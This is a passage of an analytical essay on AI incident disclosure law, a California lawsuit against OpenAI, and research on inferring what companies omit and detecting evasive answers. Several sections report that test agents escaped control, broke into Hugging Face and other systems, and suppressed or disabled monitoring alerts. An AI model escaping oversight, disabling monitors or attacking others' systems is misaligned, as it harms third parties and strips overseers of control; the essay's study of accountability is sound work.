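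They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability increases the harm an agent could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than fifty deaths. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both kinds of conduct, though far below the required scale. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that an event of exactly the type the legislature feared is good evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could answer that if the type of event were enough, the word "materially" would be redundant.

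Later disclosures have strengthened the case on deception, at least for other incidents. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than anything public in July, but it would still have to meet the test on catastrophic risk.

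In Europe, Article 73 would not have applied, because an experimental model in a laboratory is not a high-risk system on the market. The Code is more relevant, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers could still dispute whether this breach was serious enough, and how far the Code applies to a model that OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI did send the AI Office a report, neither has to tell the public.

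Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the American definition makes reporting depend on findings that the report is supposed to help officials reach. A company often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a wider danger, until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would rather base the duty on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety measures. Such a broad duty would bring in many minor reports, which they think is acceptable as long as each report takes little effort to write and companies can group the less urgent ones together.

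Even if OpenAI had clearly been required to report in July, California would have learned little new, because OpenAI's post of 21 July already contained more than the four items SB 53 requires.

### Two accounts of the same incident

A developer that files a report describes the incident at least twice, to officials and to the public. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn clients that this creates what they call dual misrepresentation risk. Investors, consumers and prosecutors can compare the public statement with the detailed report to the regulator. If the two differ, the company may face claims under both the AI law and securities or consumer law. Lawsuits of this general kind are already becoming more common. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

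Their main example is Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it also had to describe the collision to federal and state regulators. The public learned the full account only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and the judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record. In March 2025 the judge let key claims proceed, finding that the differences were enough, at that early stage, to support allegations that the statements were false and made with scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness).

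Cruise executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In the same decision, the judge held that investors could sue over "Level 4", a technical term with a published engineering definition, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would take to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel.

Some of the advice Pao and colleagues draw from this would help readers. They tell companies to use each term in the same sense everywhere and to write down the factual basis for a claim before making it. They also suggest removing words such as "all" and "every" where these might make a general message testable, and say plain, nontechnical language is safer in public. This second set of advice is sensible for a client but leaves readers worse off, because a company can make its two accounts consistent by making the public one vaguer.

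In California, nobody can obtain an incident report through a public records request. The state can share reports with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets. The public gets a yearly summary of the incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

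That summary will be anonymised and aggregated. If it records six critical safety incidents in 2026 and a developer has announced two, a reader won't know whether the six include those two, or whether the same developer had any of the others. The total might show that some incidents were never announced, but it couldn't show that any particular announcement was misleading.

One advantage of confidentiality is that engineers may write more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs won't read the result. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports so that the law doesn't punish those that look hardest for problems. But they point out that a report sitting in an agency with little authority costs almost as much as one that people use. Academics, online sceptics and employees of rival laboratories worked out much of what was important about the Hugging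 Face break-in within days, because OpenAI's post was public and they could argue about it.

A confidential report can still protect the public indirectly. A company that expects the attorney general or a court to read its report one day has a reason not to contradict it in a blog post. That reason is stronger the more likely the company thinks they are to read it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

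On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. This test is close to the federal consumer standard and does not depend on whether an incident was "critical".

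Bonta attacks OpenAI's public statements, mainly those from before the break-in. He alleges that the company assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The most damaging fact is OpenAI's own statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That is hard to reconcile with constant oversight but easier to reconcile with a looser promise of "appropriate safeguards", so the claim may depend largely on the exact words a court finds that OpenAI used.

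According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing severe risks. SB 53 forbids falsely claiming to follow such a framework.

Bonta is less specific about what OpenAI said after the break-in. He calls those statements "self-serving" and complains that they and the press coverage have evoked "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines, when the attack was foreseeable. Like Klingebiel's complaint about the phrase "gone rogue", this objection is to how OpenAI told the story, and Bonta does not identify a false sentence.

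*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum summary of California's whole complaint against OpenAI, contrasts it with other states' suits. Most of those suits allege that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users by staying silent about the incidents. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public at large as the victims. Like Larch in the Ferrow example, such victims have almost no claim under the law of half-truths, but a nuisance suit is one way for the state to act for them.

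The complaint also made public that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had privately admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the cases in the complaint, including cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI had also written to dozens of organisations to warn them that its agents had entered their systems.

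The figure of 80 needs as much care as any number in a company's own post. The complaint's introduction does not give the number of tests, so readers can't tell from it how often OpenAI "lost control", a phrase that could cover anything from a stray web request to a break-in. The figure also comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit. Still, readers can compare this total with the incidents that OpenAI has described in public, and they have it only because an official who could see both accounts decided to sue.

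California Attorney General Bonta says he has not seen enough information from OpenAI. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If so, a state with subpoena power was still relying largely on what the company had chosen to publish. A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded more openness from OpenAI about the break-in, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General).

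California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. None of the allegations has yet been tested at trial.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI has published a good deal since July, but the deception claim is mainly about what it promised beforehand. In his email, Pusateri didn't address whether those promises were accurate or explain what the state asked for and did not receive, though companies don't normally set out their defence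 in a short email to a reporter on the day of the filing.

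## What can a reader infer from what a company leaves out?

California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI for facts it had not published. Most readers can only guess what a company has left out. Economists have studied when such guesses are justified, starting from the result that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by staying silent.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of apples in boxes that hold up to a hundred. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples in each box. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with apples in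 the box therefore does best to print the true number.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among those still silent drops to 2.45, and everyone above that reveals theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to reveal their grades.

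Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer views the salesman with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that he would withhold only very unfavourable data, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Under Grossman's assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because sellers would already disclose everything. Each of those assumptions can fail after an AI incident.

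| Assumption | How it can fail after an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Statements are true, because anyone can check them later at no cost | Only the company has the logs |
| Disclosing costs nothing | Details may help attackers or people suing the company |
| Readers know that the company has the fact | The investigation may not have reached it yet |
| Readers notice that the fact is missing | Few readers know what a full account would contain |
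| Readers draw the sceptical conclusion | Many give the company the benefit of the doubt |
| Everyone agrees which news is better | A model's hacking skill may alarm a regulator and impress an investor |

Milgrom acknowledged that his own version was extreme in assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of an incident disclosure cannot verify that.

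### When the company may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. In his model, which Smith sets out, outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have any.

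A simple case shows how much companies can hide. Suppose the news about an incident is equally likely to take any value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so the average is 0.5. The company has learned the news with probability q. It can publish the exact value or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Readers judge a silent company by the average news of all silent companies. A company that knows its news will publish anything better than that average and hide anything worse, so the dividing line, x, must equal that average.

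Out of all companies, a share of 1 − q know nothing, and their news averages 0.5. Another share, qx, are hiding news between 0 and x, which averages x/2. The average for everyone who is silent is therefore

x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling, and collecting the terms gives

qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution of this quadratic equation is

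x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If q is 0.5, x is (0.707 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.41. If q is 0.9, x is (0.316 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.24. The chance that a silent company is hiding something is the share of companies hiding news divided by the share that are silent. The share hiding news is qx, or √(1 − q) − (1 − q). Adding the 1 − q that know nothing gives a total silent share of √(1 − q), so the chance is 1 − √(1 − q).

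| Chance that the company knows (q) | It hides news below (x) | Chance that a silent company is hiding news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

The surer readers are that the company knows, the worse the news they can infer from its silence. As q approaches 1, x falls to 0 and silence implies the worst, which is Grossman's result. The exact figures depend on all values being equally likely, but Smith proves that x moves in the same direction for other continuous distributions.

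Even at q = 0.9, almost a third of silent companies know nothing, so a critic who treats silence as proof of concealment would be wrong about them.

A company is also more likely to know the missing information as time passes. On 4 March, Ferrow's engineers had examined one clinic out of forty, so customers could infer little from the lack of a total. If Ferrow still had not given a total in April, customers would have good reason to expect a bad one.

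Outsiders can put pressure on a company to disclose a fact without learning the fact themselves. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) studies a version of the model in which investors may find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the less the company withholds. So a journalist who can establish only that Ferrow finished its count on 10 March still puts pressure on Ferrow to publish the result.

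### Are hidden incidents worse?

Cyber-attacks are a useful comparison because a company can often keep an attack secret indefinitely. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne describe their study of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed promptly with attacks that companies hid and outsiders later discovered. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for the disclosed attacks and 3.56% for the hidden ones.

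Investors might have been punishing the secrecy as well as the damage, but the hidden attacks also scored higher on a severity index based on the type of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach. A harder problem is that outsiders are probably more likely to discover a severe attack than a mild one, so the hidden attacks that nobody found may have been less serious than those that came to light.

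Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclose an attack once there is a 40% chance that investors already believe it happened. Companies that did not disclose attacks tended to have fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance.

On more routine matters, managers who stay silent often have nothing to disclose. *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information* uses managers' annual earnings forecasts to estimate that those who have information withhold it 17% of the time, and that only 24% of silent managers have any. It also estimates that something prevents managers from disclosing 35% of the time. If managers have no information in those cases, q is 0.65, and the simple model above predicts that informed managers would hide 37% of their news, more than twice the estimated 17%. Smith suggests that real managers may be more forthcoming because they want a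 reputation for candour or fear being sued for reporting bad news late.

The 24% figure is probably too low for AI incidents. A company must eventually announce its earnings, so a manager who hides a bad forecast only delays the news. By contrast, Amir and colleagues point out that investors will probably never hear of a cyber-attack that the company doesn't report.

### Readers are too trusting of silence

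Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had revealed or left out. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs to tell whether they had misjudged the situation or were acting on something else.

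Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so full unravelling did not happen. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of missing information.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of incident disclosures are usually in the same position. They seldom learn what a company left out, so they have little chance to correct their habits.

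In the model, companies benefit when readers are too trusting. Suppose q is 0.9, but readers treat every silent company as average and rate its news at 0.5. Companies would then hide all news below 0.5, instead of only news below 0.24. The silent companies' news would actually average about 0.30, so readers would overrate it by about a fifth of the scale.

Consumers seem to make a similar mistake. Across six experiments, *Mind The (Information) Gap* found that people did not distinguish information a marketer deliberately left out from information missing for other reasons. Even when they noticed that the marketer had withheld something on purpose, they made generous guesses about what it was.

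People may also avoid a suspicion that would hurt them. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had people play disclosure games about matters that were neutral or relevant to the receiver's self-image. Compared with neutral matters, receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it flattered them. A clinic manager who had championed Ferrow's agent might interpret Ferrow's silence charitably, although the experiment did not test customers.

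### Facts a company must have and facts it may lack

A company may know one fact about an incident but not another, so readers need to estimate separately how likely it is to know each missing fact.

| Missing fact | Is the company likely to know it? | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first alert | Yes, if it keeps monitoring records | An alert came early and nobody acted, or there was no alert |
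| Who first noticed the incident | Yes | Possibly an outsider |
| Number of test runs searched | Yes, once it says it has searched them | The search may have been small |
| Whether the model had done this before | Only after searching older logs | Little at first, more after a reported search |
| What an outside organisation lost | Often not, because the evidence is on that organisation's machines | Little at first |
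| Why the model did it | Perhaps nobody knows | Little |

A published figure sometimes shows that the company has another figure it didn't publish. Irregular, for example, needed at least an estimate of how many simulations it had run to calculate its incident rate, so lack of an estimate can't be why it left out the total.

For some facts, not knowing the answer is itself a bad sign. A developer that can't say when its first alert came, for example, either keeps poor records or had no working alerts. Silence about that date is therefore more worrying than Dye's model implies, because in that model a company that knows nothing has average news. A developer can also publish an unfavourable answer, as OpenAI did when it said it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

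The effects on other organisations are harder to establish. A developer can see the commands its model sent, but may need the victim's help to find out which files the model reached and whether anyone has used them since. Hugging Face itself needed eleven days to count the customer datasets involved. A developer's silence about these effects in the first week is therefore weak evidence of concealment. But the developer should know whether it has contacted the victim, so silence about that is harder to excuse.

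A company that doesn't know can also say so, as Ferrow did in its honest statement of 4 March. Dye's model excludes this option because an uninformed manager has no credible way to show ignorance. Ferrow can't prove its ignorance either, but it takes a risk by claiming it. If an email later showed that Ferrow had already checked all forty, its statement would be a lie, which is easier to punish than an omission.

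Omissions from a short post are less suspicious, because it can't include everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one presented. If Ferrow uses one of its five sentences to say that its backups are encrypted, readers can suspect that it had nothing more reassuring to say. The inference is rough, since Milgrom assumed that the pieces of data were comparable and independent, and facts about an incident are often neither.

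None of these methods works on an incident that readers have no reason to suspect. Before September 2026, Google's silence about Gemini's break-ins looked the same as that of a developer with nothing to report.

### Legal advice, security and privacy

A company may leave out a fact it knows for reasons other than embarrassment. For example, its lawyers may tell it to say nothing during a lawsuit. To readers, such a company looks like one that knows nothing, because its silence doesn't depend on how bad the news is. Suppose q is 0.9, but lawyers have silenced a third of the companies that know their news. Then only 60% of companies both know their news and are free to publish it. Using 0.6 for q in the formula raises x from 0.24 to 0.39, and the chance that a silent company is choosing to hide bad news falls from 68% to 37%.

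Legal advice to stay silent weakens the inference that a company is omitting bad news only if the company also withholds good news. Irregular's spokesperson, for instance, cited an ongoing investigation but still volunteered that there were "no current open issues". If lawyers let a company publish only reassuring facts, their advice explains why the other facts are missing but doesn't make those facts any more likely to be good.

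Fear of lawsuits can also push a company toward either silence or disclosure. Amir and colleagues think litigation is probably the real reason companies conceal cyber-attacks, because lawsuits almost always follow disclosure. But they also found that companies in high-technology industries, which they treated as more likely to be sued, were more likely to disclose, since being caught withholding is costly too. Even when a company has a legal duty to report, readers can't take the absence of a report as proof that nothing happened, because companies may weigh the penalty for breaking that duty against the benefits of silence, as Dye (2013) assumes in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*.

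Security is better understood as a cost of disclosing. In Smith's model, every company knows its news but pays a cost, c, to publish it. Companies hide news worth less than a cutoff, x. At the cutoff, publishing is worth x − c and silence is worth the average hidden news, x/2. These must be equal, so x = 2c. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raises the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 and the average value of hidden news from 0.1 to 0.3. Readers should conclude less from a missing disclosure when publishing it would do more harm.

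The security risk of disclosing a fact depends on the fact and on when the company discloses it. An unrepaired flaw is a good reason to withhold how a model got in, but it seldom explains why a company won't say when it noticed the intrusion. Once the flaw is repaired, describing it is less risky, so continued silence about it is more suspicious.

Victims' privacy is mostly a reason to withhold names. Ferrow could reasonably refuse to identify the twelve clinics, and readers should infer almost nothing from that refusal. But it could publish the number of clinics without identifying any of them, so privacy does little to explain a missing total. A count can identify a victim when the group is very small. If Ferrow had only one customer in a town, reporting "one clinic in that town" would identify it, but Ferrow could give the national total instead.

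## Can evasive answers be detected from the wording alone?

Readers can draw conclusions from a missing fact only if they notice it is missing. Researchers have studied how well people and software notice such omissions, mostly in political interviews and in earnings calls, where managers of a listed company present results and take questions from analysts. Software can now recognise many replies that fail to answer the question, but it is much worse at recognising replies that deceive.

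A reader can detect a non-answer from just the question and reply in a transcript, but detecting deception also requires knowing what the speaker knew. For example, Ferrow's sentence about Northgate misleads only because Ferrow knows of eleven more clinics, which no analysis of the wording could reveal.

### Listeners who miss a dodged question

People often miss a non-answer if the speaker stays close to the subject. Rogers and Norton tested this in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). According to Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012), they recorded a speaker answering a question about universal health care, then showed the same answer to three groups. One group saw it after the original question, another after a question about illegal drug use, and the third after a question about the war on terror.

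People who had heard the question about terror noticed the mismatch and rated the speaker as untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable, according to an article in The Jury Expert. Listeners usually missed less blatant dodges. Rogers and Norton attribute this to listeners spending most of their attention on deciding whether they like and trust the speaker, and assuming, in line with Grice's expectation of relevance, that the speaker is trying to answer.

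In a second experiment, listeners rated dodgers more harshly when the researchers had guided them to look for dodges. In a third, listeners preferred speakers who answered a similar question fluently over those who answered the actual question haltingly. A company can therefore make a better impression with a polished paragraph about its new safeguards than with an engineer's hesitant account of what went wrong. Readers of a blog post also have a harder task than these listeners, because there is usually no question to check the text against.

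### Unanswered questions in earnings calls

Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Does Silence Speak?*, examined whether managers withhold information during earnings calls. They had people read the 2004 calls of 681 companies and mark those in which managers left questions unanswered. Managers did this regularly. The best predictors of unanswered questions included the company's size, age and performance, its risk of being sued, and how far the chief executive's incentives depended on the share price.

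Investors seemed to interpret the silence as bad news. Wöbbeking, in *Analysis of earnings calls*, reports a similar result from 1.2 million answers, with share prices falling shortly after managers dodged questions or gave muddled replies. These investors were more suspicious than many of the players in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game. One likely reason is that everyone on a call hears the analyst ask for a particular fact, so they can easily tell when the answer leaves it out.

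Labelling millions of answers by hand is too slow, so Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, automated the process. They counted a reply as a non-answer if the manager explicitly refused to give the information, claimed to be unable to, or offered to discuss it after the call. Two online workers labelled each of 1,796 replies, and research assistants settled disagreements. The researchers then wrote search patterns for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers", refined them on 1,296 of the replies, and tested them on the other 500.

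The patterns caught 78.87% of the non-answers in the test, and 58.95% of the replies they flagged were real non-answers. The following counts are derived from these percentages and the overall accuracy of 89.20%.

| | Patterns flagged the reply | Patterns did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People had labelled it a non-answer | 56 | 15 |
| People had not labelled it a non-answer | 39 | 390 |

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 429 of the 500 replies, or 86%.

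Some errors came from small differences in wording. The patterns missed "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because they did not treat "share" as a verb of disclosure. They wrongly flagged "Ray, I don't know if you want to provide any additional color", where one executive was inviting another to reply. More seriously, the patterns cannot detect a change of subject. When someone asked Adobe's chief executive why its software cost more in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of another product, Creative Cloud. The method therefore catches managers who openly decline to answer, which Grice called opting out, but misses those who pretend to answer.

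Gow and colleagues applied the patterns to about two million replies from 2002 to 2015 and found that managers gave non-answers to roughly 11% of questions. Managers were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to leave a question unanswered if it concerned products and similar commercial matters, and this gap was wider where competition was stronger. Some were probably protecting trade secrets, so a correctly identified non-answer is not evidence of wrongdoing.

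### What newer classifiers can do

Language models can compare the meaning of a reply with the meaning of the question, so they are more likely to detect a change of subject. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to classify answers that four US presidents gave in interviews. Entrants had to sort each answer into one of three levels of clarity and one of nine narrower categories. The table follows the scheme as described in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams. The replies in the table are invented, and all respond to the question "How many clinics lost records?"

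| Clarity | Category | What Ferrow might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Twelve." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Twenty-eight of our forty clinics lost nothing." |
| Ambivalent | General | "A limited number." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Three clinics lost records permanently." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Some did, and what matters now is that we have tightened the agent's permissions." |
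| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our agent books thousands of appointments a day." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "We are not giving out numbers." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "We have not finished counting." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean permanently?" |

The organisers collected 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from 287 interviews for training and used another 237 pairs for the final test. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), 59% of the training answers were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies.

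The organisers had three annotators label the same 317 pairs and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. Among the narrower categories, it fell to 0.43 for telling general answers from implicit ones.

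The competition scored entrants by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of real cases that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right, and macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories. A perfect score is 1. The best system scored 0.89 on the three levels of clarity and 0.68 on the nine categories. The median on the three levels was 0.72, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). These scores are somewhat generous, because the organisers accepted a system's label if it matched any annotator's choice.

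The winning team first sorted answers into the nine categories, then used each answer's category to determine its level of clarity. Readers may find the same order useful, since it is easier to discuss which part of a question an answer left out than whether the answer was clear.

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a similar test built from earnings calls, which rates replies as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. An intermediate reply gives related information but sidesteps the point. The researchers first tried five levels, but human labellers agreed too little (kappa below 0.5). With three levels, two people agreed on 89 of 100 replies (kappa 0.835), and ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate level.

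Ma and colleagues used language models to label 84,000 replies and trained a small model, Eva-4B, on them. Eva-4B scored a macro-F1 of 84.9% on a separate set of 1,000 replies labeled by humans. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, came within half a percentage point of it without this training. Eva-4B did best on fully evasive replies, with an F1 of 92.4%, and worst on intermediate ones, with 80.1%. The researchers used equal numbers of all three kinds of reply in the test. Evasive replies are rarer on ordinary calls, so a larger share of the model's warnings would be false there.

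About half of Eva-4B's errors were direct replies that it labelled intermediate, typically because the speaker had hedged. One manager, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." Human labellers counted this as direct, but Eva-4B labelled it intermediate. A classifier that makes this error would probably flag many breach notices for words such as "may", whether or not the company had reason to be unsure. Eva-4B also tended to mislabel replies as direct when an analyst asked for a number and the manager listed specific actions instead.

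Newer models will probably score higher on both tests, but when trained people disagree about the right label, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned one group's preferences. Thomas and colleagues warn against using these systems' output as stand-alone evidence about a politician, and say that the labels do not show whether anyone was truthful.

### The language of deceptive executives

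Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, attempted the harder task of detecting deception. They started with 29,663 transcripts of US earnings calls from September 2003 to May 2007 and analysed the words of chief executives and chief financial officers. To decide which calls were deceptive, they checked whether the company later published corrected accounts for that quarter (a restatement). They assumed that the executives had known the original figures were wrong.

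Some restatements correct innocent mistakes, so the researchers used four definitions of a deceptive call, each requiring signs of a more serious problem. They then counted words in categories that psychologists had linked to lying and built a statistical model to score each executive's words. The table gives the results for chief financial officers.

| What made a restatement count as deception | Calls that met the definition | Chance of ranking a deceptive call above a truthful one | Deceptive share of the highest-scoring tenth |
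|---|---|---|---|
| A serious weakness in financial controls, a late filing, a change of auditor or a special filing with the SEC | 14.1% | 58% | 22% |
| Signs of irregularity, or errors in reporting revenue or main expenses | 9.9% | 58% | 15% |
| Signs of irregularity, such as an investigation or an investors' lawsuit | 8.3% | 60% | 13% |
| SEC enforcement action alleging fraud or material misstatement | 1.7% | 67% | 5% |

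The third column gives the standard measure of such models, which is the probability that the model would score a randomly chosen deceptive call higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would achieve 50%. For chief executives, the figures ran from 57% to 63%. The models did at least as well as established methods based on companies' financial accounts, but this was an advance mainly because those methods were also weak.

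In deceptive calls, both kinds of executive appealed more often to common knowledge, with phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows", and used fewer mildly positive words. Chief executives also used more extreme praise, such as "fantastic", and fewer words expressing anxiety. When the researchers compared executives with their own earlier calls, the link with common knowledge disappeared. Some people say "you know" often whether or not they are lying. The link with extreme praise from chief executives remained.

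Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledge that they could not be sure the executives knew about the misreporting, and that counting words ignores context. Their labels also depend on whether the company later restated its accounts. An executive who accurately described one part of the business to distract from another would count as truthful if no restatement followed, so we can learn little about half-truths from the study.

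In 2008 the accounting researcher Feng Li examined whether companies make their annual reports harder to read when they have something to hide. According to Larcker and Zakolyukina's summary, companies whose profits proved less lasting used more words about causes, fewer positive words and more future-tense verbs. Li also used the fog index, which rates a text as harder to read if it has longer sentences and more long words.

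Gow and colleagues question whether the fog index predicts more sophisticated measures of readability. Investors are used to long words such as "subsidiary", for example. The link with poor results may also be innocent, since a company may need longer sentences to explain a complicated loss than a simple profit. Findings based on word counts can also depend on how the words are weighted. In a 2011 study that Larcker and Zakolyukina describe, negative, uncertain and legalistic words in annual reports predicted fraud lawsuits under Rule 10b-5 only after the researchers gave more weight to rarer words.

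### Why most warnings would be false

Suppose that 10 of every 100 company statements are misleading, and that a detector correctly classifies 65% of the misleading statements and 65% of the honest ones. That is slightly better than any of Larcker and Zakolyukina's models when their accuracy on misleading and honest calls is averaged.

The detector would flag 6.5 of the 10 misleading statements and 31.5 (35%) of the 90 honest ones. An analyst who accused the companies behind all 38 flagged statements would be right only about 17% of the time.

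In general, if a share b of statements is misleading and the detector is right with probability a about both kinds, the share of its warnings that are correct is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

| Misleading statements per 100 | How often the detector is right | Statements flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 36 | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 38 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 18 | 50% |
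| 50 | 65% | 50 | 65% |

When only one statement in ten is misleading, a detector must be right 90% of the time for half of its warnings to be correct. This is why the last column of Larcker and Zakolyukina's results falls as the definition of deception becomes stricter, even though the model gets better at ranking calls. Calls that led to SEC action were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered correct warnings.

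A flag from the detector raises the probability that a statement is misleading from 10% to 17%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 6%. A regulator with thousands of filings could use the detector to decide which to check first. But it can't support an accusation against a particular company, and a reader with only one disclosure to assess gains little from it.

Non-answers are also uncommon in earnings calls, making up 14% of replies in Gow and colleagues' test. But their patterns wrongly flagged only about 9% of the other replies, and more than half of the flags were correct.

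### What transfers to AI incident disclosures

Cues to deception found in earnings calls are unlikely to work on AI incident disclosures. Larcker and Zakolyukina chose calls partly because several people write and edit a company's formal filings, and executives are seldom among them. Several people also write and edit most AI incident disclosures, usually including lawyers and seldom executives. If an engineer drafted a paragraph and a lawyer rewrote it, its pronouns and emotional words are poor evidence of what either of them knew.

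However, the method detected serious restatements about as well from the prepared speeches at the start of calls as from the answers to questions. The researchers suggest that executives may deliver even a script in their own natural style. A blog post has no such speaker, so this result gives little reason to expect the method to work on one.

There are also too few disclosures to train a detector. Larcker and Zakolyukina had more than 16,000 samples of speech for each type of executive, of which about 275 met the strictest definition of deception. AI companies have published far fewer incident disclosures, and nobody knows what proportion of them mislead. Researchers would need an equivalent of a restatement to show which ones were wrong. Later admissions can do this in a few cases, but companies that were never caught would be labeled honest in the data. If a detector became popular, companies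 could run their drafts through it and edit them until it raised no warning.

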